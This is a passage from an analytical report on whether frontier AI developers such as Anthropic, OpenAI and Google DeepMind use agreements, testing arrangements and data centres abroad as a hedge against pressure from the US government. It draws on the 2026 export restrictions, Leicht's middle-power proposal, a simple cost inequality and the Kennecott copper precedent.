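# Do AI developers use ties with foreign governments as a hedge against their own state?

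## What counts as a foreign tie, and what would make it a hedge

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and the best known outside China (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) are all American. Since 2023 these companies have formed standing relationships with other governments. British officials test their models before release, British and Australian ministers sign memorandums with their chief executives, and European regulators can demand their documents. In 2026 the US government punished and restricted Anthropic. That raised the questions of whether ties with foreign governments help a company in a dispute with its own, and whether companies seek those ties in anticipation of such a dispute.

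### The host state

The *host state* is the state where a developer has its headquarters, main staff and computing power. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it is the United States. Business scholars use the term the other way round. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Defining the Countries* calls the country with the headquarters the "home country" and the foreign country where the corporation invests the "host country". This report avoids "home" because it suggests belonging, and whether a developer belongs to a state is one of the things in dispute. "Host" implies only that the company operates on the state's territory, uses its electricity and is subject to its courts.

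The scholars' vocabulary also reflects where they expected trouble to come from. eCampusOntario's *Economic Integration, International Resource Movement, and Multinational Enterprises* uses "political risk" to mean harmful policy changes in the foreign country, and its remedy is to borrow money there. *Chinese Multinational Enterprises in Europe and Africa* comes a step closer to the present case, since the Chinese firms in it counted their own national origin among their major political risks. But their origin was a handicap in foreign markets, which is a different problem from a company's own government turning against it.

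Google DeepMind is hard to classify. Its headquarters are in London, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed its agreement with the British government in December 2025. But the agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), names Google LLC, of Mountain View, California, as the contracting party. The parent company's location seems the better guide to political dependence, which makes the United States the host state here too, and Britain a foreign government even though the laboratory is based there.

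### The kinds of tie

A *foreign tie* is any standing relationship between a developer and a government other than its host state, so a single meeting with a minister does not count. Ties differ mainly in what the developer and the government exchange.

| Tie | What the other government gets | What the other government gives | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Early sight of a model and of its dangers | Expert testing at public expense | Normally not |
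| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | A statement of intent, often with research access and data | Attention, contacts, a public endorsement | Normally not |
| Regulatory commitment | Documents, access, compliance with its rules | Lawful entry to its market | Yes, where a statute stands behind it |
| Public contract | A working product or service | Money | Yes, on both sides |
| Data centre or office | Jobs, investment, computing power on its soil | Land, electricity, permits, visas | Leases and permits are; announced plans are not |
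| State investment | A share of the profits, perhaps a say in decisions | Capital | Yes |
| Stock listing | Legal authority over the company's disclosures | Access to local investors | Yes, under securities law |

MOUs are the most visible of these and commit the parties to the least. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to explore AI in public services and continue joint research on AI risks. They also planned to use Anthropic's Economic Index, which has data on how people use its models. They declared the agreement "voluntary, not legally binding" and without effect on future procurement. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* includes the same disclaimer. The Australian Government's memorandum with Anthropic, signed in April (2026), goes further,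 stating that the company gets no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions and that the government remains free to make similar arrangements with anyone else.

In these texts, the companies make firmer promises than the governments do. Google DeepMind promises to give British testers priority technical access to its frontier models for 36 months. Anthropic promises to align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres.

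Regulation is a legally binding tie, but the obligations fall on the developer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the London defence think-tank RUSI, describes how the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office request information and documents, evaluate general-purpose models, and bring in independent experts to carry out evaluations. Hurel adds that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. None of these powers entitles a developer to European help, so the ties with the most legal force don't necessarily protect a developer best.

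Public contracts are stronger ties than MOUs because each side owes the other something. Britain's technology department chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, at first for people looking for work. Anthropic describes the project as building on its 2025 MOU, so the MOU evidently led to a stronger tie despite the disclaimer about procurement.

Some foreign ties also have the host state's approval. In its British memorandum, Google DeepMind commits to supporting the Technology Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States. The two governments set out that deal in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and its British counterpart. Such a tie is foreign by definition, but it puts little distance between the company and its host state.

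### The two testing bodies

The effects of these arrangements depend largely on two small government offices. One is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British technology department. It grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 and was, according to the OECD, the first government-backed AI safety body in the world. It was originally called the AI Safety Institute. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported the change of direction together with the Anthropic deal. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before deployment. That access depends on agreement with the developers.

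In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI released its findings six days after the announcement.

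The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with roughly the same core job, as Madison Alder reported in FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It was still called CAISI during the disputes of spring and summer 2026. That autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes voluntary testing agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

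NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also gives the American tester the task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. This matters for any developer with foreign partners, because it makes the tester partly an advocate against foreign regulators. The tester also belongs to the department that issues export orders.

At first the British and American offices worked very closely together. Alder reports in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* that AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the American institute under an agreement between the two. A developer that gave AISI access to its models was therefore hardly acting without the US government's knowledge.

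The two bodies have since grown less alike in capacity and independence. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, reports that the American centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader or current stream of published research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House wants the centre's staff to report to it informally. If that is right, a British test result is more useful to a developer in a dispute with Washington than it was in 2024, because the British testers don't work for the US government.

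### When a tie is a hedge

A *hedge* is a tie that leaves the developer better off if its host state turns against it, whether or not anyone made the tie for that purpose. The test compares the same developer under the same pressure with and without the tie. An office that a company opened to recruit engineers can therefore be a hedge, while an agreement that an executive privately thinks of as insurance is not one if Washington can end it with a letter. Companies seldom put their motives on paper, but outsiders can examine what a tie does, which is reason enough to consider motive and effect separately.

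A tie can be a hedge even if it makes a quarrel between a developer and its government more likely, because the definition depends on whether the tie would help the developer once a quarrel had begun. If officials in Washington resent the tie enough, it might leave the developer worse off overall.

As for what "turning against" a developer involves, the US government has several means of pressure:

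- A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it bars the company from specified federal work.
- An export control directive requires a company to obtain a licence before it makes a technology available abroad or to foreign nationals.
- An executive order of June 2026 provides for a nominally voluntary government preview of certain models before release, with a classified threshold for which models qualify.
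- Equity stakes, which Trump has favoured since the government took a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, would put the state among a developer's owners.

Against pressure of this kind, a tie works as a hedge only if it meets three conditions. First, the host state must be unable to cancel it, even indirectly by leaving the agreement formally in force while barring the company from supplying what it covers. Second, the tie must have value while the host state is hostile. A tie with a government that itself depends on Washington may lose its value just when the developer needs it. Third, the developer must be able to use the tie in time, because it may lose its customers if help takes a year to arrive. Pressure can come quickly; RUSI recounts, for example, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive on 12 June 2026, three days after the company launched its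 Fable 5 model.

Anthropic's memorandum with Britain meets some of these conditions better than others. The US government has no authority over a document signed by a British minister, so in the literal sense it cannot cancel the memorandum. But the memorandum's most substantial part is research on Anthropic's models, and Lutnick's letter required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The passage Hurel quotes makes no exception for an ally's testers. Whether or not the Commerce Department meant to exclude them, such an order could block that research while the memorandum remained in force.

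The memorandum's text also offers little while the host state is hostile. It doesn't oblige Britain to buy from Anthropic, take the company in or speak up for it, and Britain could let the arrangement lapse as soon as it became awkward. Anthropic might still have a minister who knows the company, and officials who have tested its earlier models and can form their own opinion of an alleged flaw. That could help, since the June directive arose partly from a disagreement over how serious one such flaw was. The memorandum is therefore a hedge of small and uncertain value, but a quick one, because the contacts already exist and AISI has shown that it can publish within a week.

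Suppose an American developer owns a data centre in an allied country. The building meets the first condition, but the service it provides does not, unless the developer has some lawful way to keep running its models there. The US government cannot move the building, and the local government has jobs and tax revenue to protect. But the site makes money by running models, and those models belong to an American company that must obey American orders. An order against access by foreign nationals applies to foreign customers wherever the servers are.

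In a dispute with its own state, the developer would still have computing power that it could rent out or use for work the state's order does not cover, and a foreign government that stands to lose money. This is more useful than a memorandum, but the developer cannot move the site if the second government also becomes difficult. A finished data centre is available at once, while one that still needs planning permission and a grid connection is years away and no use in a dispute that lasts weeks. Announcements can blur this difference. The UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* says only that OpenAI "may also explore" new research infrastructure in Britain.

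There are four competing views of what such ties amount to. The *protection* view is that a foreign government that uses, tests or profits from a developer's models gains a reason to defend the developer, and that a host state facing several such governments will hesitate before it acts. The *ordinary business* view is that companies sign these agreements because foreign governments are customers, regulators and suppliers of land and electricity, and that the companies would sign the same agreements even if relations with Washington were excellent. The *futility* view is that the host state controls the company and its technology, so it can shut off whatever the foreign partner values. The *disloyalty* view is that a developer that can call on several governments isn't properly accountable to any of them, and that its host state is right to distrust it because of the ties.

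Some of these views are compatible. The ordinary business view is mostly about motive and the protection view mostly about effect, so both could be true of the same memorandum. The futility and disloyalty views are harder to reconcile. If foreign ties give a developer no power to resist its host state, they can hardly have put the developer beyond that state's control, although officials may still resent the ties.

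## The case that foreign ties protect a developer and restrain its host state

The most developed version of the protection view is Anton Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (March 2026). Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote it a week after Pentagon head Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That threatened the company's work for both the Pentagon and other defence contractors while it was preparing to go public. A court might overturn the designation, but Leicht thought this would be little relief to a company trying to go public before OpenAI.

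Some Europeans saw a chance to bring Anthropic to Europe. Leicht rejects that idea because the company's computing power and investors are in America. He proposes instead that American developers gradually shift a "sizeable minority" of their computing, business and cooperation with governments to allied democracies. He would be just as happy for OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do this as Anthropic.

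### Leicht's plan

Leicht still regards American leadership in AI as the best realistic option, but he worries that a bad American government might end up controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at most kinds of mental work. Allies could push the United States to behave better if they held something it needed, and they could offer companies somewhere else to go if it behaved badly anyway. He calls allies in that role "a credible threat if the U.S. overreaches".

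The allies Leicht has in mind are *middle powers*, states such as Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Australia that have influence but no leading frontier developer. Data centres on their soil would give them some control over the world's supply of AI. Leicht compares them to the oil exporters of OPEC, some of which have gained bargaining power from single-digit percentage shares of world supply. If a group of countries could switch off a tenth of the computing power that runs finished models for users, prices would jump everywhere, even if those countries had been using most of it themselves.

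Data centres would also help these countries enforce contracts. The countries have to import frontier AI, and an American supplier might break its contract because Washington told it to or because another customer paid more. A government with the supplier's data centre on its territory could respond by stopping the site from serving anyone else. Leicht adds that if AI replaces workers, income tax revenue falls, and the profits that replace those wages are mostly taxable in the United States. Even a small share of a developer's corporate tax could then matter a great deal to a middle power.

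Leicht argues that a government can switch off a data centre wherever it is built, including in America, so a developer is safer dealing with several governments than relying on the one that had just threatened it. He therefore calls the plan a hedge for the laboratories. Spreading sites across countries mainly protects a developer against losing all of them. Suppose each of two governments has a one-in-ten chance of closing the sites on its soil, and neither decision affects the other. A developer with all its sites in one country has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. If it divides them equally between the two countries, that chance falls to 1 per cent, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 19 per cent. Accepting a larger risk of serious damage to reduce the risk of ruin is usually a good trade, provided the American government can't close the sites in both countries.

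Leicht lists several ways for allies to attract developers. Governments could award long contracts for frontier systems in public administration and national security, the kind of work the Pentagon had just taken away from Anthropic. They could do this almost at once, since they control the money. State investment funds, pension funds and large established companies could supply more capital than private markets outside America can. Countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment could serve cooperative developers first. Faster permits, on-site power plants and lower corporate taxes would make it easier to build.

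Leicht also wants exceptions to copyright and data protection law, so that developers can train models in allied countries as freely as in America. Without them, a developer might have thousands of staff and several data centres abroad but still make all its leading models in the United States. He calls this the main failure to avoid, because the most valuable part of the company would remain under American control.

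The last part of the plan is to reassure Washington. Leicht suggests starting with Canada and much of Europe, since some of America's closest security partners may not want to risk offending it. The coalition would present the project as buying American. It would invest in American companies and build infrastructure for them, and the US government could set limits on how much technology left the country. He expects the administration would retaliate immediately if it thought allies were taking its developers away.

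Reassuring Washington seems to be the shakiest part of the plan. The US government would have to accept as ordinary commerce a project that Leicht has publicly recommended as a counterweight to it. Reassurance also makes the ties less useful as a hedge, even though it makes them easier to create, because if Washington sets the limits, it will presumably set them too low for allies to threaten it or for a developer to defy it.

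The plan would also take time. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that produces a podcast on AI, Leicht estimated that a country would need to get a large data centre running within 18 to 24 months to interest a developer. Even at that speed, a data centre begun when Hegseth made his announcement would not have been running by the time of the June directive.

### When a developer can afford to refuse

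Leicht doesn't put his argument in mathematical form, but a simple inequality shows when such a plan would change a developer's decision. Suppose the host state makes a demand, such as dropping a limit on military use of a model, and threatens to punish the developer if it refuses. The developer refuses when

c > p(D + kF)

Here c is what complying would cost the developer, and p is the chance that the state carries out its threat. D is the developer's domestic business, and F is its foreign business. The host state's *reach*, k, is the share of the foreign business that the state can shut off on its own. The right-hand side is the loss the developer should expect if it refuses.

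In this invented example, complying costs the developer 30, the threat has a 50% chance of being real, and the developer's total business is worth 100.

| Domestic business (D) | Foreign business (F) | Reach (k) | Expected loss from refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 40 | Complies |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 25 | Refuses |
| 50 | 50 | 0.2 | 30 | Could go either way |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 | Complies |

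A developer with four fifths of its business at home gives in to its host state's demands. If it moves enough business abroad to split the total evenly, and the state can't shut off any of the foreign half, the developer can refuse. But it loses this advantage if the state can shut off just a fifth of the foreign half.

With these numbers, the developer refuses only if D + kF is below 60, which is c divided by p. If the state has no reach, the developer can keep almost 60 per cent of its business at home and still refuse. With a reach of 0.4, it has to move about two thirds of its business abroad. At 0.6 or above, moving business abroad is never enough, because even a developer with no domestic business would expect to lose at least 30 by refusing. So a developer that wants to protect itself should care more about reducing the host state's reach than about finding more foreign customers.

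Leicht's proposals affect different parts of the inequality. Foreign government contracts increase F. Data centres and training in allied countries reduce k only where American orders can't stop them. A developer that took the contracts but kept its computing power in America would have more foreign business to lose and no better protection for it.

Real values are hard to find. Malay Mail (2025) reported Anthropic's statement that nearly 80 per cent of consumer usage of Claude, its AI model, came from outside the United States. This is only weak evidence that D is already small. The figure measures usage rather than revenue and leaves out business customers, so it is a poor guide to how much money Anthropic would lose in either market.

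The evidence about reach is better. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, businesses that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that the duty to comply fell on the company that supplied the models, so it made no difference who ran the platform. For those two models, k was close to 1 while the restriction lasted. The order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so it doesn't establish k for the whole company.

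The inequality also shows that foreign growth lowers the expected loss from refusing only when it replaces domestic business, as it does in the table. Suppose instead that the developer keeps its domestic business of 80 and increases its foreign business from 20 to 80. If the state has no reach, the expected loss from refusing is still 40, and the developer still complies. The new business might nevertheless help it survive. Losing 80 out of 160 is a disaster, but losing 80 out of 100 may bankrupt a company committed to years of spending on data centres. Expected loss doesn't capture that difference, so the inequality probably understates the value of a hedge to such a company.

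### Raising the host state's own costs

Foreign governments can help a developer even if its host state can still shut off all of its business. If they make punishing the developer more damaging for the host state, the host state becomes less likely to carry out its threat, and p falls. If allied pressure reduces p from 0.5 to 0.25 for the fully exposed developer in the last row of the table, the developer's expected loss from refusing falls from 50 to 25, and it refuses. Any developer in the example would refuse once p fell below 0.3, wherever its customers were.

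A host state that restricts a developer's foreign business also hurts other countries. An order that cuts off every foreign customer does the developer the most damage, but it also gives the most foreign governments a reason to complain. The host state may therefore find it more useful to threaten such an order than to issue it.

Companies have tried this strategy before. *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* (Moran, 1973) uses the case of Kennecott, an American copper company that expected Chile to nationalise its El Teniente mine. According to *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses* (Simpson, 2011), a post on a personal blog, Kennecott sold 51 per cent of the mine to the Chilean state for $80 million in the 1960s, lent that money to the joint venture, and insured the loan with the US government. The US Export-Import Bank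 lent another $110 million. Kennecott then signed long-term sales contracts with European and Asian customers, and sold the right to collect the payments to European banks for $30 million and to Japanese institutions for $15 million. Robert Haldeman, who ran its Chilean operations, said the aim was that nobody could expropriate the company without "upsetting relations to customers, creditors, and governments on three continents".

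Chile still nationalised the mine in 1971. But Moran calculates that Kennecott had received about $115 million in profits since 1964, on a mine initially worth $69 million, and that it left with at least $93 million in compensation, which was the $80 million it had lent plus interest. Anaconda, the other big American copper company in Chile, had relied on its own investment and fared differently. Kline notes in *The role of transnational corporations in Chile's transition* that this contrast prompted new research on how to manage political risk.

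The alliances seem to have affected the price of nationalisation but not the decision to nationalise. Moran reports that people in Santiago had expected the next president to be a Christian Democrat or a conservative, for whom a little more international pressure might have mattered. Kennecott had not foreseen a mass movement for nationalisation. The same is probably true of an AI developer's own government. Foreign pressure may sway undecided officials, but not those who have made punishing the developer a matter of principle or popularity.

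Kennecott also had an advantage that an American AI developer would lack in a dispute with Washington. Its most powerful supporter was the US government, and its opponent was a heavily indebted country that needed foreign lenders. The AI developer would be opposing the most powerful state in the alliance, and its foreign supporters would depend on that state in many other ways.

The reaction to the June 2026 restrictions shows how foreign governments could hurt a state that restricts its own developer. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that "It is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. European politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders joined calls for Europe to control its own AI, as Shamir recounts in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*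 (2026). The Trump administration wants the world to use American AI, so it had reason to dislike these responses.

But most of these politicians wanted to depend less on American AI, not to defend Anthropic. If governments respond to the punishment by no longer buying American AI, the host state loses customers, but so does Anthropic, which makes this an expensive form of protection. A letter from more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts, which asked the US government to lift the restrictions, was closer to direct support. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates the letter to within a week of the order.

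Leicht himself doubted that foreign anger would matter much in June. He told Axios that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration reconsider. This is consistent with his March essay, in which he argued that allies should build up their leverage, which implies that they had too little. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and all fifty of the top-ranked models.

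In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht describes a way for allies to restrain Washington that relies less on their own strength. A country builds a data centre for a developer, which promises in writing to release its models there whenever they go on sale in America. If the US government then considers restricting exports to that country, the developer has good reason to lobby for an exception, because it has a contract to honour and could lose the data centre. Nvidia, which makes the chips, also has reason to lobby. The ally doesn't have to make threats, because American companies with influence in Washington are already objecting.

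Leicht prefers such deals with developers to agreements with the US government, which can use an agreement on AI to extract concessions on something else. His example is Britain's Technology Prosperity Deal, where American negotiators brought in food safety standards. But deals with developers aren't safe either. He adds that OpenAI backed out of its planned British data centre project, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

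His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that developers would be powerless once the US government had decided that a model was dangerous. Leicht largely accepts this. He thinks the promise would protect an ally only against an order that let American companies buy a model but kept it from foreign ones. He expects security concerns to be modest in such cases, since the government would already be trusting the whole American market with the model. He considered the Fable 5 dispute different because nobody in any country could use the model when he spoke. For the most capable models, he thinks shared security standards would matter more than data centres. The proposal would therefore protect routine sales of models fairly well, but would protect a developer much less in a dispute like the one in June.

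### Concentration of power

Some writers on AI risk have a reason, unrelated to developers' interests, to want developers to have several government partners. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, starts from the observation that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out an order or can tell the press about it. If AI systems did their jobs and obeyed one person, that check would disappear. The paper considers heads of state among those most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, along with military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

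Its remedy is to ensure that no single person controls the most capable systems, and some of its recommendations involve other countries. It suggests that governments could share decisions about AI through a formal agreement like the wartime Quebec Agreement, which set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee on nuclear weapons. They could instead support frontier AI development and the supply of computing power in more than one country. It also recommends that companies tell allied countries about their models' abilities where possible, and that foreign governments be among those with access to AI that is very good at strategic planning.

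These recommendations suggest an argument that a developer with several government partners is harder for one executive to command. Suppose a president orders a developer to give him exclusive use of a powerful model, or to remove the rules that stop the model from helping him break the law. If foreign testers have already examined the model, he can't easily keep its existence secret. If the developer has partners and income abroad, it can more easily refuse him.

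Forethought favours sharing information and decisions with other countries, but it never claims that a testing agreement or a foreign contract would protect an American company from an American president. Leicht makes a related claim, that the worst version of the United States shouldn't be in charge of AGI, but he is writing about the balance between countries, not about whether a president can give orders to a company.

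Forethought's later publications are less directly relevant to this argument because they concern projects that governments would run. *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, and that it would therefore be better for a coalition of democracies to build it than for a single country to do so. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also tentatively favours an international project, but lists the concentration and abuse of power among the possible drawbacks of such a project compared with regulated private companies. Governments that jointly controlled one project might check one another, but their project would replace the competing companies that check one another now. It is reasonable to infer from this work that a private developer with several government partners might preserve both checks,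 though Forethought does not say so in any of these publications.

For this purpose, ties that bring independent testing matter more than ties that protect revenue. Forethought thinks the greatest danger of AI being built with secret loyalty to one person comes from company leaders. A large foreign contract would make a developer's chief executive less dependent on the president but no more accountable. Independent testing restrains both the executive and the president, since testers can discover what the company has built as well as what the government has asked for. By this argument, an agreement with AISI could be more useful than a much larger sales contract, although it would hardly change the developer's finances.

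Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. It still expects them to help, partly because some are hard for one person to remove, and partly because a leader might never consider seizing power unless an easy opportunity arose. Foreign testing can reduce such opportunities, but it is of little use against a leader who has already decided to seize power and can order the developer to stop cooperating with the testers.

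### Loyalty and reputation

One objection to the inequality is that it assumes a developer decides only by comparing losses. Executives may feel that they owe their country obedience, or that some demands are wrong regardless of what they would lose by refusing. They also care what their staff, customers and the public think of them.

Most of this fits the inequality as it stands. Complying with a demand can damage a developer's reputation, especially if foreign customers conclude that it will do whatever Washington asks. That damage is part of c. In the table, the developer with four fifths of its business at home complies because it would lose 40 by refusing and only 30 by complying. If complying would also lose it more than 10 in trust, it refuses. Foreign partners can therefore make a developer more likely to refuse simply because it doesn't want to disappoint them.

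Refusing can also damage the developer's reputation, even if the state never carries out its threat. If r is that damage, the developer refuses when c > p(D + kF) + r. Without r, the developer with half its business safely abroad refuses by a margin of only 5, so it complies if being called unpatriotic does more damage than that.

The loyalty problem is worse for the protection view if foreign ties themselves make officials more hostile. The table assumes that the chance of punishment stays the same when a developer moves business abroad. If the move raised that chance from 0.5 to more than 0.6, it would cancel the whole benefit of the foreign half. There is some sign that this can happen. Reed said in the 80,000 Hours interview that, according to Wired, the June restrictions were partly a response to Anthropic's giving the South Korean company SK Telecom access to Mythos, because the administration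 alleged that SK Telecom had ties to China. Leicht replied that the episode was irrelevant to deals about equal market access. Even if he is right, a foreign tie may still have helped bring on the punishment. He also advises reassuring Washington and avoiding public offers that would let the administration portray Anthropic as disloyal, which suggests that he takes this risk seriously.

The inequality doesn't apply to people who won't bargain at all. An executive who believes a company must obey every lawful order will comply however much business it has abroad, and one who thinks a particular use of AI is monstrous may refuse even if it ruins the company. Foreign ties matter to executives between these extremes, who would like to refuse but are unsure whether the company could survive it.

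## The case that the ties are ordinary business, and what the record says about motive

Foreign ties might protect a developer from its own government even if the developer didn't form them for that purpose. On the ordinary business view, protection was never the purpose. That view fits the reasons developers themselves give, which are customers, safety testing and, in OpenAI's case, helping the United States.

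### Customers

Anthropic tends to announce an agreement with an Asian government alongside a new office and a list of clients. Its long June 2026 post about opening in Seoul was mostly about business, with one paragraph on its memorandum with South Korea's science ministry (Anthropic, 2026). The internet company NAVER had given Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to its entire engineering organisation, and Samsung SDS was deploying Claude to staff across Samsung Electronics. Chris Ciauri, who runs Anthropic's international business, called Korea "one of the fastest-growing markets in the world", according to Yoo in *Anthropic Lands in South Korea Amid Fallout from Mythos Export Controls* (2026).

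The October launch in Singapore was similar. The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* reports that Anthropic's near-term priority there was to build up its sales operation. Its existing customers include GovTech, the state's technology agency, where more than 1,500 engineers and technical staff use Claude Code, and the sovereign wealth fund GIC, which is introducing Claude to its investment teams.

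OpenAI makes the same case for Britain. When it signed its memorandum in July 2025, the company said Britain was among its top three markets for paid subscribers and for developers building on its models (OpenAI, 2025). Civil servants were already using its technology in Humphrey, a set of tools for reducing administrative work, and in a chatbot that advises small businesses.

Governments also make the rules in these markets. In the Australian Government's memorandum, Anthropic commits to upholding Australian law and values "so as to maintain strong social licence for investment". Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests a more calculating motive, that officials who depend on OpenAI's tools will become more inclined to favour the company in policy decisions. This is Engadget's inference, and OpenAI has not said it. Even if it is right, the UK memorandum would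 protect OpenAI against British regulators, not against the US government.

### Safety testing

Anthropic (2026) says its commitment to work with Australia's AI Safety Institute is central to its memorandum with the country, and promises to share findings about its models and take part in joint evaluations. The company says this mirrors its arrangements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, and that early access has helped governments form an independent view of frontier AI and helped developers make their models safer. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) gives similar reasons for Google DeepMind's expanded work with the institute, describing that work as foundational research on security and safety.

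Testing also helps sales. At the Singapore launch, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said that safety sets the company apart from its competitors, because a large bank would hesitate to deploy a model unless it trusted how the model handled things like user data and bias. Such a bank would presumably trust a government institute's evaluation more than the developer's own assurance.

If testing is a real reason for these ties, developers should make similar agreements with their host state, and they have. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, six months before Anthropic signed its British one. The government technology news site MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind made its British commitment first, promising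 testers there priority access in December 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced its American agreement in May 2026. Google had no quarrel with the administration comparable to Anthropic's, so the order in which a developer signs probably reveals little about which government it fears.

The testing explanation fits Europe less well. Constantin reports in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (2026) that the EU's AI Office, despite its legal powers, has struggled to get access to frontier models, including Mythos. Constantin also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over what outside reviewers publish. Developers apparently prefer government testing when they can set some of the terms, which suggests that their choice of testers is partly a business decision. This needn't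 be bad faith. Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and it has asked governments to take the power to block catastrophically dangerous deployments.

### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI describes its largest foreign programme as serving American policy. It launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 as part of Stargate, the data centre project it had announced with President Trump in January (OpenAI, 2025). The company would help a country build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to its language and public services, and raise a fund for start-ups with local money. In return, the country would invest in expanding Stargate and thus in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI wanted ten projects in the first phase and said it would pursue them "in coordination with the US government".

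The US government has a substantial role in this programme. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI would work with the government, which controls exports, to determine where OpenAI's technology could go. OpenAI's security paper for the programme lists three guiding principles: keep the lead in the technology, build an international coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI", and maintain the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

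The first agreement came within weeks. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. It also describes Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. OpenAI thanked Trump for making the deal possible.

In the previous section's inequality, a deal like this raises F, the developer's foreign business, but it also raises D by bringing foreign money into the developer's American sites. The host state's reach, k, is likely to be high too, because the US government helps decide where the technology goes. A developer that wanted to be able to refuse its host state's demands would design almost the opposite arrangement.

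OpenAI might be telling Washington what it wants to hear. Leicht advises allies to present his plan as a way of buying American, so patriotic language alone is weak evidence of motive. The investment in American sites is stronger evidence against a hedge, since it would tie OpenAI more closely to the United States.

Axios also offers a commercial explanation, calling global expansion one key to making OpenAI's massive investments pay off. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Stargate plans to sell ‘democratic AI’ to the world* sees a gain in soft power, and says OpenAI's rhetoric casts both the company and the United States as benevolent. The government OpenAI warns about in its own texts is China's. In a June 2025 policy paper, OpenAI (2025) presents its country deals as part of an American competition with a Chinese government determined to lead the world in AI by 2030.

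### Washington's help against foreign rules

Developers also ask their host state for help against other governments. In March 2025, OpenAI's submission on the US AI Action Plan included a passage about copyright that asked the US government to work against other countries' attempts to impose their legal rules on American AI companies. CAISI's official tasks include resisting such rules, so a developer in dispute with a foreign regulator can turn to the same American office that tests its models.

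Constantin reports that Anthropic has pushed Washington for broader export controls. The present rules name particular companies and places, and Singapore isn't among them, so OpenAI and Google have sold advanced AI to Singapore-registered arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Anthropic already bars Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries from its frontier models. It would therefore lose less from broader controls than its competitors would, although it may also believe in them for security reasons.

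Requests like these fit badly with a plan to depend less on the United States. A developer that relies on American pressure against foreign regulators, or on American export law against its competitors' customers, has more to lose from a dispute with the US government. It may also strengthen powers that officials can later use against it, as they did with Anthropic's own models in June 2026. A company might still make such requests while trying to reduce its dependence, since its lobbyists in Washington and its sales staff in Singapore need not be following the same plan.

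### The agreements in order

The dates and terms of a company's agreements offer a rough test of its motives, which public statements can't establish. If Anthropic used foreign agreements as a hedge, we would expect it to have signed more of them, or asked for different things, after its break with the Pentagon. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, and the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon issued its formal designation in March.

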